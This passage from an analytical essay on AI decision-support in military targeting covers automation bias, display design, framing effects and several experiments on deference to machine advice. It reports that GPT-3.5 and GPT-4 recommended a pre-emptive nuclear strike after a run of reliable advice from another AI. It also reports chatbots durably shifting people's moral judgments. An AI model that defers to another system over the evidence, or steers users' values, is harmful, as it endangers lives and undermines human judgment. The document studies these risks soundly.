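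False alarms explain much of why people dismiss warnings. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 targets have a serious, unnoticed problem. An alert that catches four of the five, but also goes off for 20% of the sound targets, produces 203 warnings, of which 199 are false. A commander who dismisses all of them is right 98% of the time but misses all four real problems. If the false-alarm rate falls to 2%, there are about 24 warnings, which a busy staff could check, and one in six is real.

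Better alerts are therefore an alternative to silence. Moral reminders can also be true every time and still be useless. "This strike may kill civilians" applies to hundreds of lawful strikes, and after the tenth the commander learns nothing from it. "A clinic opened 80 metres from this target in March" gives the commander new information. The argument from ignored warnings justifies dropping general reminders, but it is a poor reason to withhold specific facts such as the clinic's location.

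Wood and Rebera suggest treating human judgment as a finite resource. On that view, each pointless reminder uses up some of the attention a commander will need for a harder case later in the day. Designers could set a daily limit on how often the system interrupts each commander, and have it reserve those interruptions for cases where new information might change the commander's choice.

### What a silent screen still shows

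A display without moral comment still reflects somebody's values, because somebody chose the columns. This is the air-defence table with only two operational measures:

| Option | Chance of success | Expected deaths among own troops |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0 |
| B | 75% | 1 |
| C | 40% | 3 |

Option A is now best in both columns, so the commander no longer faces a dilemma and would need an unusual reason to choose anything else. The 12 expected civilian deaths haven't changed, but nothing on the screen shows the commander that there is anything to weigh. The same is true of a list sorted by time, distance and fuel, the measures described in public accounts of Maven.

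The strict form of silence defeats its purpose of leaving the moral decision to the commander, because it removes the information that makes the decision a moral one. Supporters of silence should prefer the milder form, which includes expected civilian deaths but goes no further. Even then, they need to decide which other facts about civilian harm to show, such as the 30% chance that the basement is full, and that choice can determine whether the strike goes ahead.

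Users may also assume that no warning means no problem, which is how errors of omission arise. An empty space beside a target could mean that the software checked for civilians and found none, that it never checked, or that its makers designed it not to show such warnings. Each possibility calls for a very different response from the commander. A short status line, such as "Civilian presence: last checked 2016" or "This system does not assess civilian harm", would remove the ambiguity. Either line would let the commander know whom to ask next without giving moral advice.

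### When human advisers can fill the gap

One argument for leaving ethics to people is that commanders already have lawyers and chaplains to advise them on it, so the software can stick to the facts. This argument is strongest for the decision to go to war. A cabinet usually has days to decide, and ministers can question advisers in person and consult people who disagree with each other. They would lose little if an AI system's output left out ethics, provided that the advisers were independent and the ministers listened to them.

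Leaving ethics to people works much less well in a fast air campaign. At ten minutes a target, a legal review of 1,000 targets in a day would take 21 lawyers working eight-hour shifts, about as many people as the whole targeting cell in the US Army's Maven exercises. A commander could send the lawyers only the tenth of the targets where a strike would most endanger civilians, which would take about two lawyers. But at this speed, the software would probably have to pick out those targets. It would then be assessing civilian harm and deciding which cases deserve moral attention, so ethics would no longer be left entirely to people.

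It may still be good for the system to send its ethical concerns to the legal adviser, who would raise them with the commander. This would preserve some of the practice that Ringquist and Thompson want officers to have, and it would spare the commander a screen full of alerts. This arrangement needs enough lawyers, though, and the United States has recently moved hundreds of them to other work. Chaplains could not take their place because doctrine keeps them out of targeting decisions.

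Human advisers also need their own sources of information. If a lawyer works from a summary that the same software wrote, the legal advice will also omit anything the summary left out. The outdated entry for the Minab school would have misled a lawyer too.

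## Whether users defer too much to AI advice

A commander or lawyer who reads a faulty summary can still catch the mistake by checking the summary against something else. Since the 1990s, researchers have measured how often people catch such mistakes, and their results vary widely. Students in a simulator followed a machine's wrong instructions about two times in three. West Point cadets, who had to give their own answer before seeing any advice, followed wrong advice about one time in twelve.

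### Errors in a simulated cockpit

*Automation*, a report for NASA by the psychologist Linda Skitka, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simplified flight simulator. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and gave instructions. These students knew the aid made mistakes and that the gauges and map were always right.

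The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events. Students with the aid caught 59% of those six, while students without it caught 97%. (The report's discussion gives 65% for the aided group, which doesn't match its results.) On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these six instructions. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one followed none.

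Even so, the aided students responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the unaided students, because the aid helped them with the ordinary events. A military staff could see a similar improvement with targeting software and reasonably want to keep it. But the staff's remaining errors would cluster where the software is weak. If it is good at finding missile launchers but bad at noticing new clinics, the staff could make fewer errors overall while the people in the clinics are in more danger.

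The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Even so, those who said it let them offload responsibility for the gauges and map tended to make more errors. It seems that people can be sceptical of a machine and still stop checking the gauges because the machine is there.

Professional crews make these errors too. In a 1992 NASA study, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues gave airline crews a simulated emergency in which they had to decide which engine to shut down. Three quarters of the crews with an automated checklist shut down the less damaged engine, compared with a quarter of those with a paper checklist. The paper checklist may have helped because crews had to work through the readings themselves.

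Someone who follows wrong advice may not have looked at the contrary evidence, may have discounted it, or may have seen it without taking it in. Showing that evidence beside the advice should help a commander who wouldn't have looked for it. It will help less if the commander has already decided to discount it, as those who bypassed the alerts before the Minab strike reportedly had.

### Friendly or enemy aircraft

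In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. Participants then got advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. Some participants read that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training", while others read that it was still being tested.

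In Horowitz and Kahn's study, people changed their answer 23% of the time. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that novices distrust AI, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot come closest to trusting it the right amount.

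These differences are small, and changing an answer is only a mistake if the advice is wrong. When people who had done badly in practice changed their answers, they were right about half the time if they knew little about AI and nearly 70% of the time if they knew a lot.

The task was also very hard for most of these people. In practice rounds with no time limit, they got 53% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Someone who is nearly guessing has little reason to prefer their own answer, so following the AI may have been sensible. A minister looking at a satellite image could be in the same position, but a trained image analyst would not.

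### West Point cadets and civilians

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. The last three rows of this table cover only the easier trials with AI advice, where looking carefully was enough to find the right answer.

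| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer after any advice | 14% | 23% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed AI advice when it was wrong (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Recorded as rejecting right AI advice, as a share of these trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The rates for changing an answer come from the study's tables, and the civilian figure matches the 23% in the full survey. The study's text gives 6.5% and 11.6% instead, with no explanation for the difference. The two rows on wrong advice differ because the lower figures seem to include trials in which the AI was right and there was no wrong advice to follow.

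By either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice about half as often as the civilians. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may be the reason. The cadets were also much better at the task, but the gap remained when the researchers adjusted for practice scores, knowledge of AI, age and sex. The cadets, all at an American academy, took the survey in 2025, three years after the civilians. Many people got used to chatbots in those years, and the researchers could not separate the effect of that change from the effect of being a cadet.

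The figures behind Kahn and colleagues' conclusion that both groups reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice look unreliable. The AI was right in only about half of these trials, so if cadets rejected good advice in 44.4% of all trials, they kept their answer in nearly nine out of ten cases where the AI was right. Most of them had probably already given the same answer as the AI and had nothing to change, so the real rate of algorithm aversion could be much lower.

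Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser was well tested (8.5% against 4.6%). The description made almost no difference to civilians (11.7% against 11.4%). These figures appear only in the study's text, so they are on its lower scale. Kahn and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that cadets match their trust to the evidence. That would be sensible outside a laboratory, because testing usually makes a system more reliable, but in this experiment the well-tested adviser was no more likely to be right. A vendor's claim that its system is well tested might therefore influence officers more than it influences the public.

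### A false warning of nuclear attack

Misidentifying an aircraft in a survey has no real consequences, and people might be more careful if they thought they were starting a war. Tao's undergraduate thesis project, *AI-nuclear integration*, put 113 people through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each crisis, they had 105 seconds to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean nuclear launch, and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

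Some participants also saw an AI's risk assessment. In the fifth crisis the indicators looked fairly calm, but the AI put the chance of an attack at 67% and recommended a pre-emptive nuclear strike.

| What participants had seen in the first four crises | Launched in the fifth |
|---|---|
| No AI | 8.8% |
| An AI that was reliable every time | 31.4% |
| An AI that made one obvious mistake | 9.1% |

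Many people trusted the AI over the data in front of them after it had made four good forecasts, but one bad forecast was enough to prevent this. The groups were small, though, and the gap between 8.8% and 31.4% amounts to about eight people. Nobody got the same warning from a human expert, so the result may show deference to any adviser with a good record. Most participants also had no relevant expertise.

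Tao gave the same task to two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times in each condition. Without AI advice, neither model launched in the fifth crisis. After a run of reliable advice, GPT-3.5 launched nine times out of ten and GPT-4 four times. Both models are very old by now, but designers who want one AI to check another should still have the checker assess the raw data before it receives the other system's conclusion.

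### How doctrine affects trust

An armed force can also train its people to trust or distrust a machine. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares two American air-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Both track incoming aircraft and missiles and can fire without a human command, although a person can stop them.

The Army preferred to run the Patriot missile defense system automatically because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Critics said the Army's training relied on rote drills and gave operators little practice in judgment. Patriot units were involved in three friendly-fire incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In two of them, the system classified allied aircraft as threats, and three people died. In some of these incidents, the system was not in automatic mode, and an operator confirmed the wrong target.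 Human approval added very little protection because the Army had taught operators to react quickly and trust the system.

The Navy was more sceptical of its equipment. Several qualified sailors take part in identifying each aircraft, and a 1991 training manual warns them that the equipment that reads an aircraft's identification signal may be faulty. But the manual also says they must assume the aircraft is an enemy if time is short and they receive no correct signal, so a crew that follows it is still likely to shoot even while doubting the equipment.

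Two systems facing different threats are weak evidence about doctrine in general, but they show why a laboratory finding about individuals may not apply to a headquarters. A cadet who would question a ranked list in an experiment might simply approve it in a unit whose standing orders make the top option the default.

### What happened aboard the *Vincennes*

The USS *Vincennes* was using Aegis when it shot down the airliner Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988. Writers on AI draw opposite lessons from the case. French and Lindsay say the crew accepted the computer's mistaken identification. The West Point study and *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, which share an author, say that Aegis correctly identified a civilian aircraft and that the crew rejected or failed to recognise this.

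The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) supports neither version. Aegis did not identify the aircraft as either a fighter or an airliner. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the report that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft, which was a job for people.

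The mistake began when a sailor checking the aircraft's identification signal on a separate indicator briefly saw a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. He had probably left the equipment set to the range of the airport at Bandar Abbas, which military aircraft also used, and picked up a signal from one of them. Aegis itself recorded only the airliner's actual code. But the sailor announced an F-14, and others repeated it. One officer stood up and told the captain that it might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge this.

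The crew then got the altitude wrong. Aegis showed the airliner climbing steadily, but a petty officer reported that it was descending towards the ship, and by the end he was shouting. The captain's main adviser on air defence passed this on without looking at the readout on the console in front of him. He later told investigators, "I reacted to people". The captain had less than a minute to make the final decision. He was also fighting Iranian gunboats, and his ship was turning so sharply that books fell off the desks.

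So the crew trusted a stray reading that a person had misattributed, and ignored accurate data about the aircraft's climb. Above all, they trusted each other, and each report of a threat made the next one easier to believe, which fits Arkin's idea of "scenario fulfillment".

The department was investigating its own weapon system, and Navy leaders had feared that Aegis would be blamed, according to Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*. But the crew of another ship, the USS *Sides*, also saw the aircraft climbing, which supports the recorded data.

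Believing the data might not have saved the airliner. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the false report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, because the aircraft was still heading for the ship, had not answered repeated warnings, and could have attacked from its real altitude.

The display layout made the mistake easier to make. The large screens that the captain and his senior officers watched couldn't show altitude in real time, so anyone who wanted it had to read it off a smaller display. Crowe suggested showing on the large screen whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The defence secretary promised changes to the displays and psychological testing for operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. A similar change for a commander choosing between strike plans would put the most important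 fact about civilians on the main screen instead of two clicks away.

### What reduces deference

Skitka tested several remedies in a second simulator experiment with 144 students, who flew alone or in pairs. Skitka told some students that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and told others that they had to. A third group also heard about automation bias and the two kinds of error it causes. Half of the students saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction.

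| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| You can check | 3.84 |
| You must check | 3.31 |
| You must check, and here is how people go wrong | 2.59 |

Only the explanation of automation bias made a reliable difference. The order to check, the "Verify" prompt and a second person had no clear effect. Even the best-trained students followed 43% of the wrong instructions, and none of the remedies reduced the number of problems students missed when the aid did not flag them.

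This suggests that adding a line of text or an extra signature is unlikely to fix deference. The second student also had a page of multiplication problems to do, and a military lawyer with no other work might perform better, but few headquarters have such a lawyer.

Letting people see the AI fail looks more promising. Tao's participants launched far less often if the AI had made an obvious mistake earlier, and an armed force could easily build such a mistake into an exercise. But people might learn to ignore the AI altogether. The AI was wrong in Tao's final crisis, so the result doesn't show whether the same people would have dismissed a true warning.

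Holding people accountable for their decisions has had weaker results. Mosier, Skitka and Heers told some airline pilots in a simulator that they would be accountable, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but they may already have been more careful people. Some pilots also remembered seeing confirming signals that had never appeared. An investigation that relies on a commander's memory could therefore get a sincere but false account.

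Another remedy is to have people commit to a judgment before they see the advice. Everyone in the nine-country and West Point experiments did this, which may be one reason so few cadets followed wrong advice, but neither experiment had a comparison group that saw the advice first. In a more direct test in 2021, with 199 people and a simulated AI, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos compared ordinary AI explanations with designs that forced people to think, for example by making them decide before the AI's answer appeared. The forcing designs reduced overreliance, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A procurement officer who relies on user preference could therefore easily choose a design that does less to reduce overreliance.

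Questions and objections can help too. In 2023, Danry and colleagues found that people were better at spotting bad reasoning when an AI turned its explanation into a question than when it told them the answer. Chiang and colleagues reported in 2024 that a language model playing devil's advocate against an AI's recommendation could help groups rely on that AI more appropriately. These results lend some support to the Socratic adviser, though neither experiment involved a military decision.

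In a 2023 paper, the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed software that shows the evidence for and against each hypothesis, instead of making a recommendation, and leaves the user to decide. At Minab, such a display could have shown the old database entry, which pointed to a naval base, alongside the newer evidence of a school. But the software would have needed that evidence, and somebody would have had to consider that the site might be a school.

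Miller and colleagues later tested a version of this idea. People made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than with a plain recommendation, but they also ignored good information slightly more often.

Many intelligence analysts learn a technique called analysis of competing hypotheses, in which they list rival explanations in a table and mark how well each piece of evidence fits each one. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami tested it on 50 analysts, without any AI, in a study published in 2018. Analysts who used the technique were better at judging which information was useful, but their final probability estimates were slightly less accurate than those of analysts who didn't. Combining several analysts' estimates improved accuracy substantially. People can weigh evidence badly even when they can see all of it, so a commander might do better to collect independent judgments from three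 staff officers than to study one thorough table.

### Advice that has no right answer

Researchers can only say that someone defers too much if they know when the advice was wrong. This was easy to establish in these experiments because each aircraft was either friendly or not. Parts of the air-defence decision also have a factual answer, such as whether there are people in the basement. The simulator studies give good reason to fear that a commander won't ask about this if the software hasn't flagged it.

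Two careful officers could agree on every fact and still choose differently between options A and B. If the software ranks B first and the commander picks B, an observer can't tell whether the commander agreed with the ranking or just accepted it. Testing is also less informative for a moral ranking than for a forecast. Engineers can compare a forecast of civilian deaths with what happened, but no trial can establish how many points a civilian's life should be worth. A moral ranking labeled "extensively tested" might still impress officers.

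Researchers can test for deference without deciding which option is best. They could show half the commanders in a study a list with option A at the top and the other half a list with option B at the top, and give both halves the same facts. If most commanders in each half chose the option listed first, the order would be strongly influencing their choices. Experiments on moral advice use this kind of comparison.

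None of the experiments described here tested generals or ministers. They may defer less than students, because they are used to overruling advisers and would take a real war more seriously than a survey. Or they may defer more, because a real system could give them months of good advice before its first serious mistake, and could draw on thousands of indicators they have no time to read.

Many leaders will also never use the software themselves. The captain of the *Vincennes* didn't normally use his own readout, because he thought his operators were better trained to read it. A minister who hears a recommendation from a trusted general can't easily tell whether the general questioned the AI's answer or simply passed it on.

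## How framing and moral advice change judgments

*The moral authority of ChatGPT* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) tested whether moral advice changes people's judgments about the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody sacrifices one. Participants first read an answer that argued either for or against the sacrifice. ChatGPT wrote the answers, and at that time it would argue for either side if someone rephrased the question. The researchers attributed each answer either to ChatGPT or to a "moral advisor". Some participants then judged whether to switch the trolley to a track where it would kill one person, and others judged whether to push a large stranger off a bridge to stop it.

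The advice shifted judgments in both versions, and in the bridge version it reversed the majority view. It had almost the same effect when people knew it came from a chatbot. Eighty percent of participants said they would have judged the same way without advice. Many of them may have been right, since advice doesn't change everyone's mind. But the judgments they thought they would have made still depended on which advice they had been randomly assigned to read.

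The study has two weaknesses. Krügel and colleagues recruited 1,851 people but analysed only the 767 who could later identify both the adviser and the advice. People who remember advice may be more likely to follow it, so the effect on everyone else could be smaller. The study also had no group without advice, so the results can't show which side's arguments changed people's judgments.

*What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026) included such a group in a study of 1,168 people, who answered up to nine dilemmas in German. Advice to keep to a moral rule raised the estimated share of people who did so from about 42% to 56%, while advice to pursue the best overall outcome had no detectable effect. Attributing the advice to an AI rather than a human expert made almost no difference. If officers responded in the same way, advice from software could dissuade them from harming civilians more easily than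 it could persuade them to do so.

### Whether explanations protect people

Designers often hope that explanations will protect users by letting them reject bad reasoning. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), by the same three researchers as the trolley study, tested part of this idea on 1,269 people. Participants followed the advice about equally often whether they saw an argument for it or only the recommendation, and this was also true when the advice came from a "moral advisor". The researchers suggest that advice gives people an easy way out of a dilemma. A commander who wants a way out might take any recommendation and use the reasons mainly to justify the choice afterwards.

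An experiment in Moscow suggests the opposite. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) gave 165 people 18 dilemmas. Some heard six actors, posing as fellow participants, agree on answers that most people would reject. Others heard a robotic voice give the same answers, either alone or with a sentence or two of philosophical reasoning. A researcher played the voice from a recording, and no AI was involved. The voice with reasons influenced people about as much as the six actors did, and clearly more than the voice alone.

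People who heard the actors agreed aloud but then wrote down something different for 56% of their answers. For people who heard the reasoning voice, the figure was 2.6%, which suggests that they had really changed their minds. However, the paper defines conformity as closeness to answers "derived from the control group", which received no advice. Taken literally, this definition would make the most conformist group the least influenced. The interviews support the researchers' interpretation, since people who heard only the bare answers called the AI a "soulless machine" or said it needed more training. Still, the scoring needs clarification before anyone relies on the result.

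In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), younger and older adults judged the trolley cases and then read an AI's arguments against their answers. About 32% reversed their judgment on the switch case and 37% on the bridge case. Some people change their answer whenever someone asks again, so these figures probably overstate the effect of the arguments.

None of these three experiments found that reasons made people harder to sway. They also didn't compare good reasons with bad ones, the comparison that matters most to a designer who expects commanders to spot bad advice. Explanations are useful for auditing a system, but designers shouldn't count them as a safeguard for the reader until someone makes that comparison.

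The effects can also last. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative. A chatbot then tried to persuade them to judge acts they had rated harshly more leniently, and acts they had rated leniently more harshly. Harsh ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and to 6.8 two weeks later. Lenient ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and then to 4.7. Ratings barely changed after conversations with a second chatbot that avoided moral topics, yet participants found the two chatbots equally convincing.

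Teng and colleagues report that further checks ruled out the possibility that the change came from the tendency of extreme ratings to drift towards the middle when people repeat them. This was a concern because the acts in the comparison condition started closer to the middle. Half a point is a small change, but a staff officer might talk to the same assistant every day for a year.

### Cadets choosing between soldiers and civilians

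The closest experiment to a commander's choice is reported in *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025). It involved 62 US military cadets with an average age of 19, who worked for three months in a simulated command centre, 41 with a humanoid robot assistant and 21 with a human one. The cadets then had to choose who would die in a war scenario, with five options ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers (6 million deaths in total) to sacrificing all the civilians (4 million).

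Each cadet first chose without advice. The assistant then recommended in writing that they minimise total deaths, and 30 of the 62 changed their answer. It then recommended minimising civilian deaths, and 28 of those 30 changed again. About the same share of cadets changed their answer on the robot's advice as on the human's (49% and 48%). Very few cadets wrote that they were just following the assistant. Most gave moral reasons, such as the lower death toll or the duty of soldiers to bear the risks of war.

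The cadets had committed to an answer before they saw any advice. This safeguard seemed to work well when the question was whether an aircraft was hostile, but it gave much less protection here. Wolff also found that people often abandoned an earlier moral decision when advice opposed it. That isn't necessarily a failure, since a good argument should sometimes change a person's mind. But the assistant persuaded many of the cadets in one direction and then in the other without giving them any new facts.

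By their final answer, 19 cadets were more protective of civilians than at the start, and only one was less so. But Tossell and colleagues always gave the two recommendations in the same order, and no control group answered three times without advice. Some cadets may have changed their answers because being asked again suggested that they should. The civilian-protection advice may also have had more influence because it came last, or because it was closer to what most cadets already believed.

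*Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2023) is a Belgian study in which 31 cadets using a simulated drone decided whether to attack an enemy when the strike might also kill allied troops. The cadets received either no help, information about the risks, or a recommendation, which are close to the options a designer chooses between. In a later experiment, *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), the AI was either aggressive or conservative, and it influenced cadets' decisions in the morally difficult cases.

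However, officers don't always follow what a system shows them. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 Australian trainee officers video clips in which a stranger approached friendly troops. Participants could shoot by clicking a mouse. Some clips had labels that looked like the output of AI object recognition, and some of those labels were wrong. The labels did not detectably improve or worsen the participants' decisions.

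Dobos and colleagues think the trainees trusted their own eyes. The trainees could see whether the stranger was holding a rifle or a camera, so they had little need for a label. A commander who reads that a strike will kill 12 people can't tell by looking at the screen whether the figure is right or how much a life should count. Software is likely to have more influence over these judgments.

### Lives saved and lives lost

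Even a system that gave no advice would have to put the facts into words, and the wording can change what people choose. In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first, safer programme. Another group read the same options described in terms of deaths. Under the first programme 400 people would die, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first programme.

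When dozens of laboratories repeated the experiment, they found an effect about half as large as the original. Part of the effect may come from ambiguity, because "200 people will be saved" could mean "at least 200". David Mandel found that the effect disappeared when the text said "exactly", though other researchers have found framing effects even after removing the ambiguity.

Expertise doesn't seem to protect people much from framing effects. In a 1982 study, 84% of doctors preferred surgery to radiation for lung cancer when they read that 90% of patients survived the first month after surgery, but only half did when they read that 10% died. Valerie Reyna and colleagues reported in 2014 that US intelligence agents showed larger framing effects than college students across 30 problems, and were more confident in their answers. In 2018, Lior Sheffer and colleagues found strong framing effects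 among serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The last two studies are the best evidence that framing affects people with responsibility for security or government, although neither group was choosing targets.

Suppose 60 civilians live around the air-defence post. Plan A, which uses the large bomb, kills 12 of them on average, and plan B, which uses the smaller guided bomb, kills 3. If the software reports deaths, A looks four times as bad as B, but the plans look much closer if it reports 48 and 57 survivors. If it instead reports the survival rate among the 600 people in the wider district, the figures are 98% for A and 99.5% for B, and the plans look almost the same.

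Describing the plans in terms of deaths could draw a commander to plan A, which offers a chance of avoiding deaths altogether. Tversky and Kahneman's students took more risks when they read about deaths, and plan A is the gamble, since the basement may be empty or full. "About 57 of the 60 residents survive" might make B more attractive. This is an extrapolation, and the effect may be weaker here because A's average toll is so much higher, but the possibility is a reason to test a display before deciding that one wording is more compassionate.

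### Choosing by what is easiest to defend

People can also give different answers depending on whether they choose between options or state what the options are worth. In a 1988 study, Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Paul Slovic described two road-safety programmes in Israel. The first would cost $55 million and result in 500 deaths a year. The second would cost $12 million and result in 570. When people chose between them, 67% took the first. Other participants saw the same figures with one cost missing and filled in the amount that would make the programmes equally good. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the first programme.

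The first programme costs $43 million more than the second and saves 70 more lives, or about $614,000 a life. Most people seemed willing to pay that when choosing between the programmes, but not when stating a price. Slovic calls this the prominence effect. People asked to choose give extra weight to the most important attribute because a choice based on it is easier to justify.

On the roads this favoured saving lives, but in a 2015 article Slovic argued that in foreign policy it favours security. Leaders may sincerely say they value the lives of foreign civilians, and then choose the more secure option every time the two conflict. This fits the long record of governments that promised to prevent genocide and then did not act. Simpler explanations also fit, such as that leaders never valued those lives as much as they said, or that they doubted intervention would work. Slovic applies laboratory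 findings to history, which is weaker evidence than an experiment on officials.

If Slovic is right, the effect could lead officers to choose plans that conflict with a ranking based on their own stated values. An officer in a quiet office might say that destroying the post is worth 20 civilian deaths, which ranks B first. During a battle, the same officer might choose A because a 90% chance of success is easier to defend to a superior. It isn't obvious whether the earlier figure or the later choice shows the officer's real values. A display could point out the conflict: "Your stated limits favour B, but you have selected A." The officer could then change the plan or explain why the earlier figure was wrong.

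### A survey about bombing Iran

In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino studied how Americans weigh the lives of their own soldiers against those of foreign civilians. In their imaginary war, Iran had attacked a US aircraft carrier and an American invasion had stalled. Participants could continue the invasion and lose 20,000 American soldiers, or bomb the Iranian city of Mashhad to shock Iran into surrender. The strike described varied between groups.

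| Strike on Mashhad | Preferred the strike |
|---|---|
| Conventional bombs, 100,000 civilian deaths | 67% |
| Nuclear weapon, 100,000 civilian deaths | 56% |
| Nuclear weapon, 2 million civilian deaths | 48% |

Raising the number of civilian deaths twentyfold, an increase of 1.9 million, reduced support by only eight percentage points. Changing the weapon while keeping the number of deaths the same reduced it by 11 points. When another version offered a negotiated peace, about 40% preferred the nuclear strike. The diplomatic option therefore had a bigger effect than the additional deaths, which is a strong reason to include non-violent options in any list of plans.

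The wording of the question also affected the answers. While 48% preferred the strike that killed 2 million people, nearly 60% said they would approve of it if the president had already ordered it. Charli Carpenter and colleagues have argued that surveys of this kind prime people to accept war crimes. The respondents were also ordinary Americans answering an online survey, whereas a general would have lawyers, a chain of command and perhaps some knowledge of how nuclear weapons affect cities.

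Each person in the main comparison saw only one death toll, either 100,000 or 2 million. Both figures are too large to imagine, and a person who reads only one has nothing to compare it with. If the same people had seen both, many would probably have reacted more strongly to the difference. This is a good reason to show a commander several plans at once.

### The details of the display

In a 1996 experiment, the psychologist Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. Those who saw only one dictionary offered more for a spotless one with 10,000 entries than for one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered more for the larger one. The number of entries was hard to judge without another number to compare it with. A commander who sees only one plan may have the same difficulty judging an estimate of three civilian deaths.

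However, comparing plans side by side makes leaders choose between them, which triggers the prominence effect. A designer could show the plans together but first ask leaders how many civilian deaths the objective would justify.

Preselecting an option can have a large effect on what people choose. In a 2003 experiment by Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein, 42% of people agreed to be organ donors when they had to opt in, and 82% when they had to opt out. With no default, 79% agreed. In Sheffer and colleagues' study, politicians favoured whichever policy the researchers described as the status quo, and did so more than members of the public. A strike display should therefore open with no plan selected, even if this means an extra click for the commander.

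Colours hide differences between numbers. Suppose a display turns amber at 5 expected civilian deaths and red at 15, a scheme similar to the traffic-light signal that an Israeli military source described. Plan A is amber, while B and the night raid, C, are both green, so the display doesn't show the three-death difference between them. A's colour is also misleading because it reflects an average of possible results that would each be green or red.

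Labels for the people at risk matter too. In *What I don't know can hurt you*, Danielson, Conway and Vonasch ran five experiments with 2,204 people about a pilot who could bomb a dangerous enemy but would also kill a bystander. Few endorsed the bombing if the bystander was an innocent civilian, but over twice as many did if nobody knew who the bystander was. "Unidentified persons in basement" is an accurate description before the drone has checked, but it could make plan A seem more acceptable than "families may be sheltering" would. Under the First Additional Protocol, anyone whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian, so "presumed civilians" would be a better label.

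The type of mission can change how much details about a victim matter. In *Trolley dilemma in the sky*, Air Force cadets and civilian students controlled simulated remotely piloted aircraft. They were less willing to sacrifice one person to save five when that person had a higher social "value", and this effect was much weaker on firefighting missions than on military ones. A display that gives one victim's profession but only a number for the others could therefore bias the choice.

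The evidence for these effects comes from very different people:

| Design choice | Who has taken part in experiments | What is extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths or survivors | Students, doctors, intelligence agents and politicians | The effect on a choice between strikes |
| A preselected plan | The public, and politicians shown a "status quo" policy | The effect on officers |
| A moral recommendation | The public and military cadets | The effect on senior commanders and ministers |
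| Plans shown singly or together | People pricing consumer goods | The effect on any military decision |
| "Unidentified" or "civilian" | People judging an imaginary pilot's choice | The effect on officers choosing real targets |
| A colour or a number | Nobody in the studies described here | All of it |

The order of the plans belongs near the bottom of this table. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2015 that the order in which professional philosophers read trolley cases changed their judgments, and that the philosophers were no more resistant to this effect than other academics. Expertise in ethics therefore does not prevent order effects, but reading one case after another is different from scanning a list of three plans.

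### Showing two framings at once

Every wording of these facts affects the reader. An obvious remedy is to show more than one, for example "about 3 of the 60 residents die and 57 survive". This adds only half a line and tells the commander how many people are at risk, which neither the 3 nor the 57 shows alone. In a 2001 experiment by the political scientist James Druckman, people who read both versions of the disease problem made choices roughly midway between those of people who read only one or the other.

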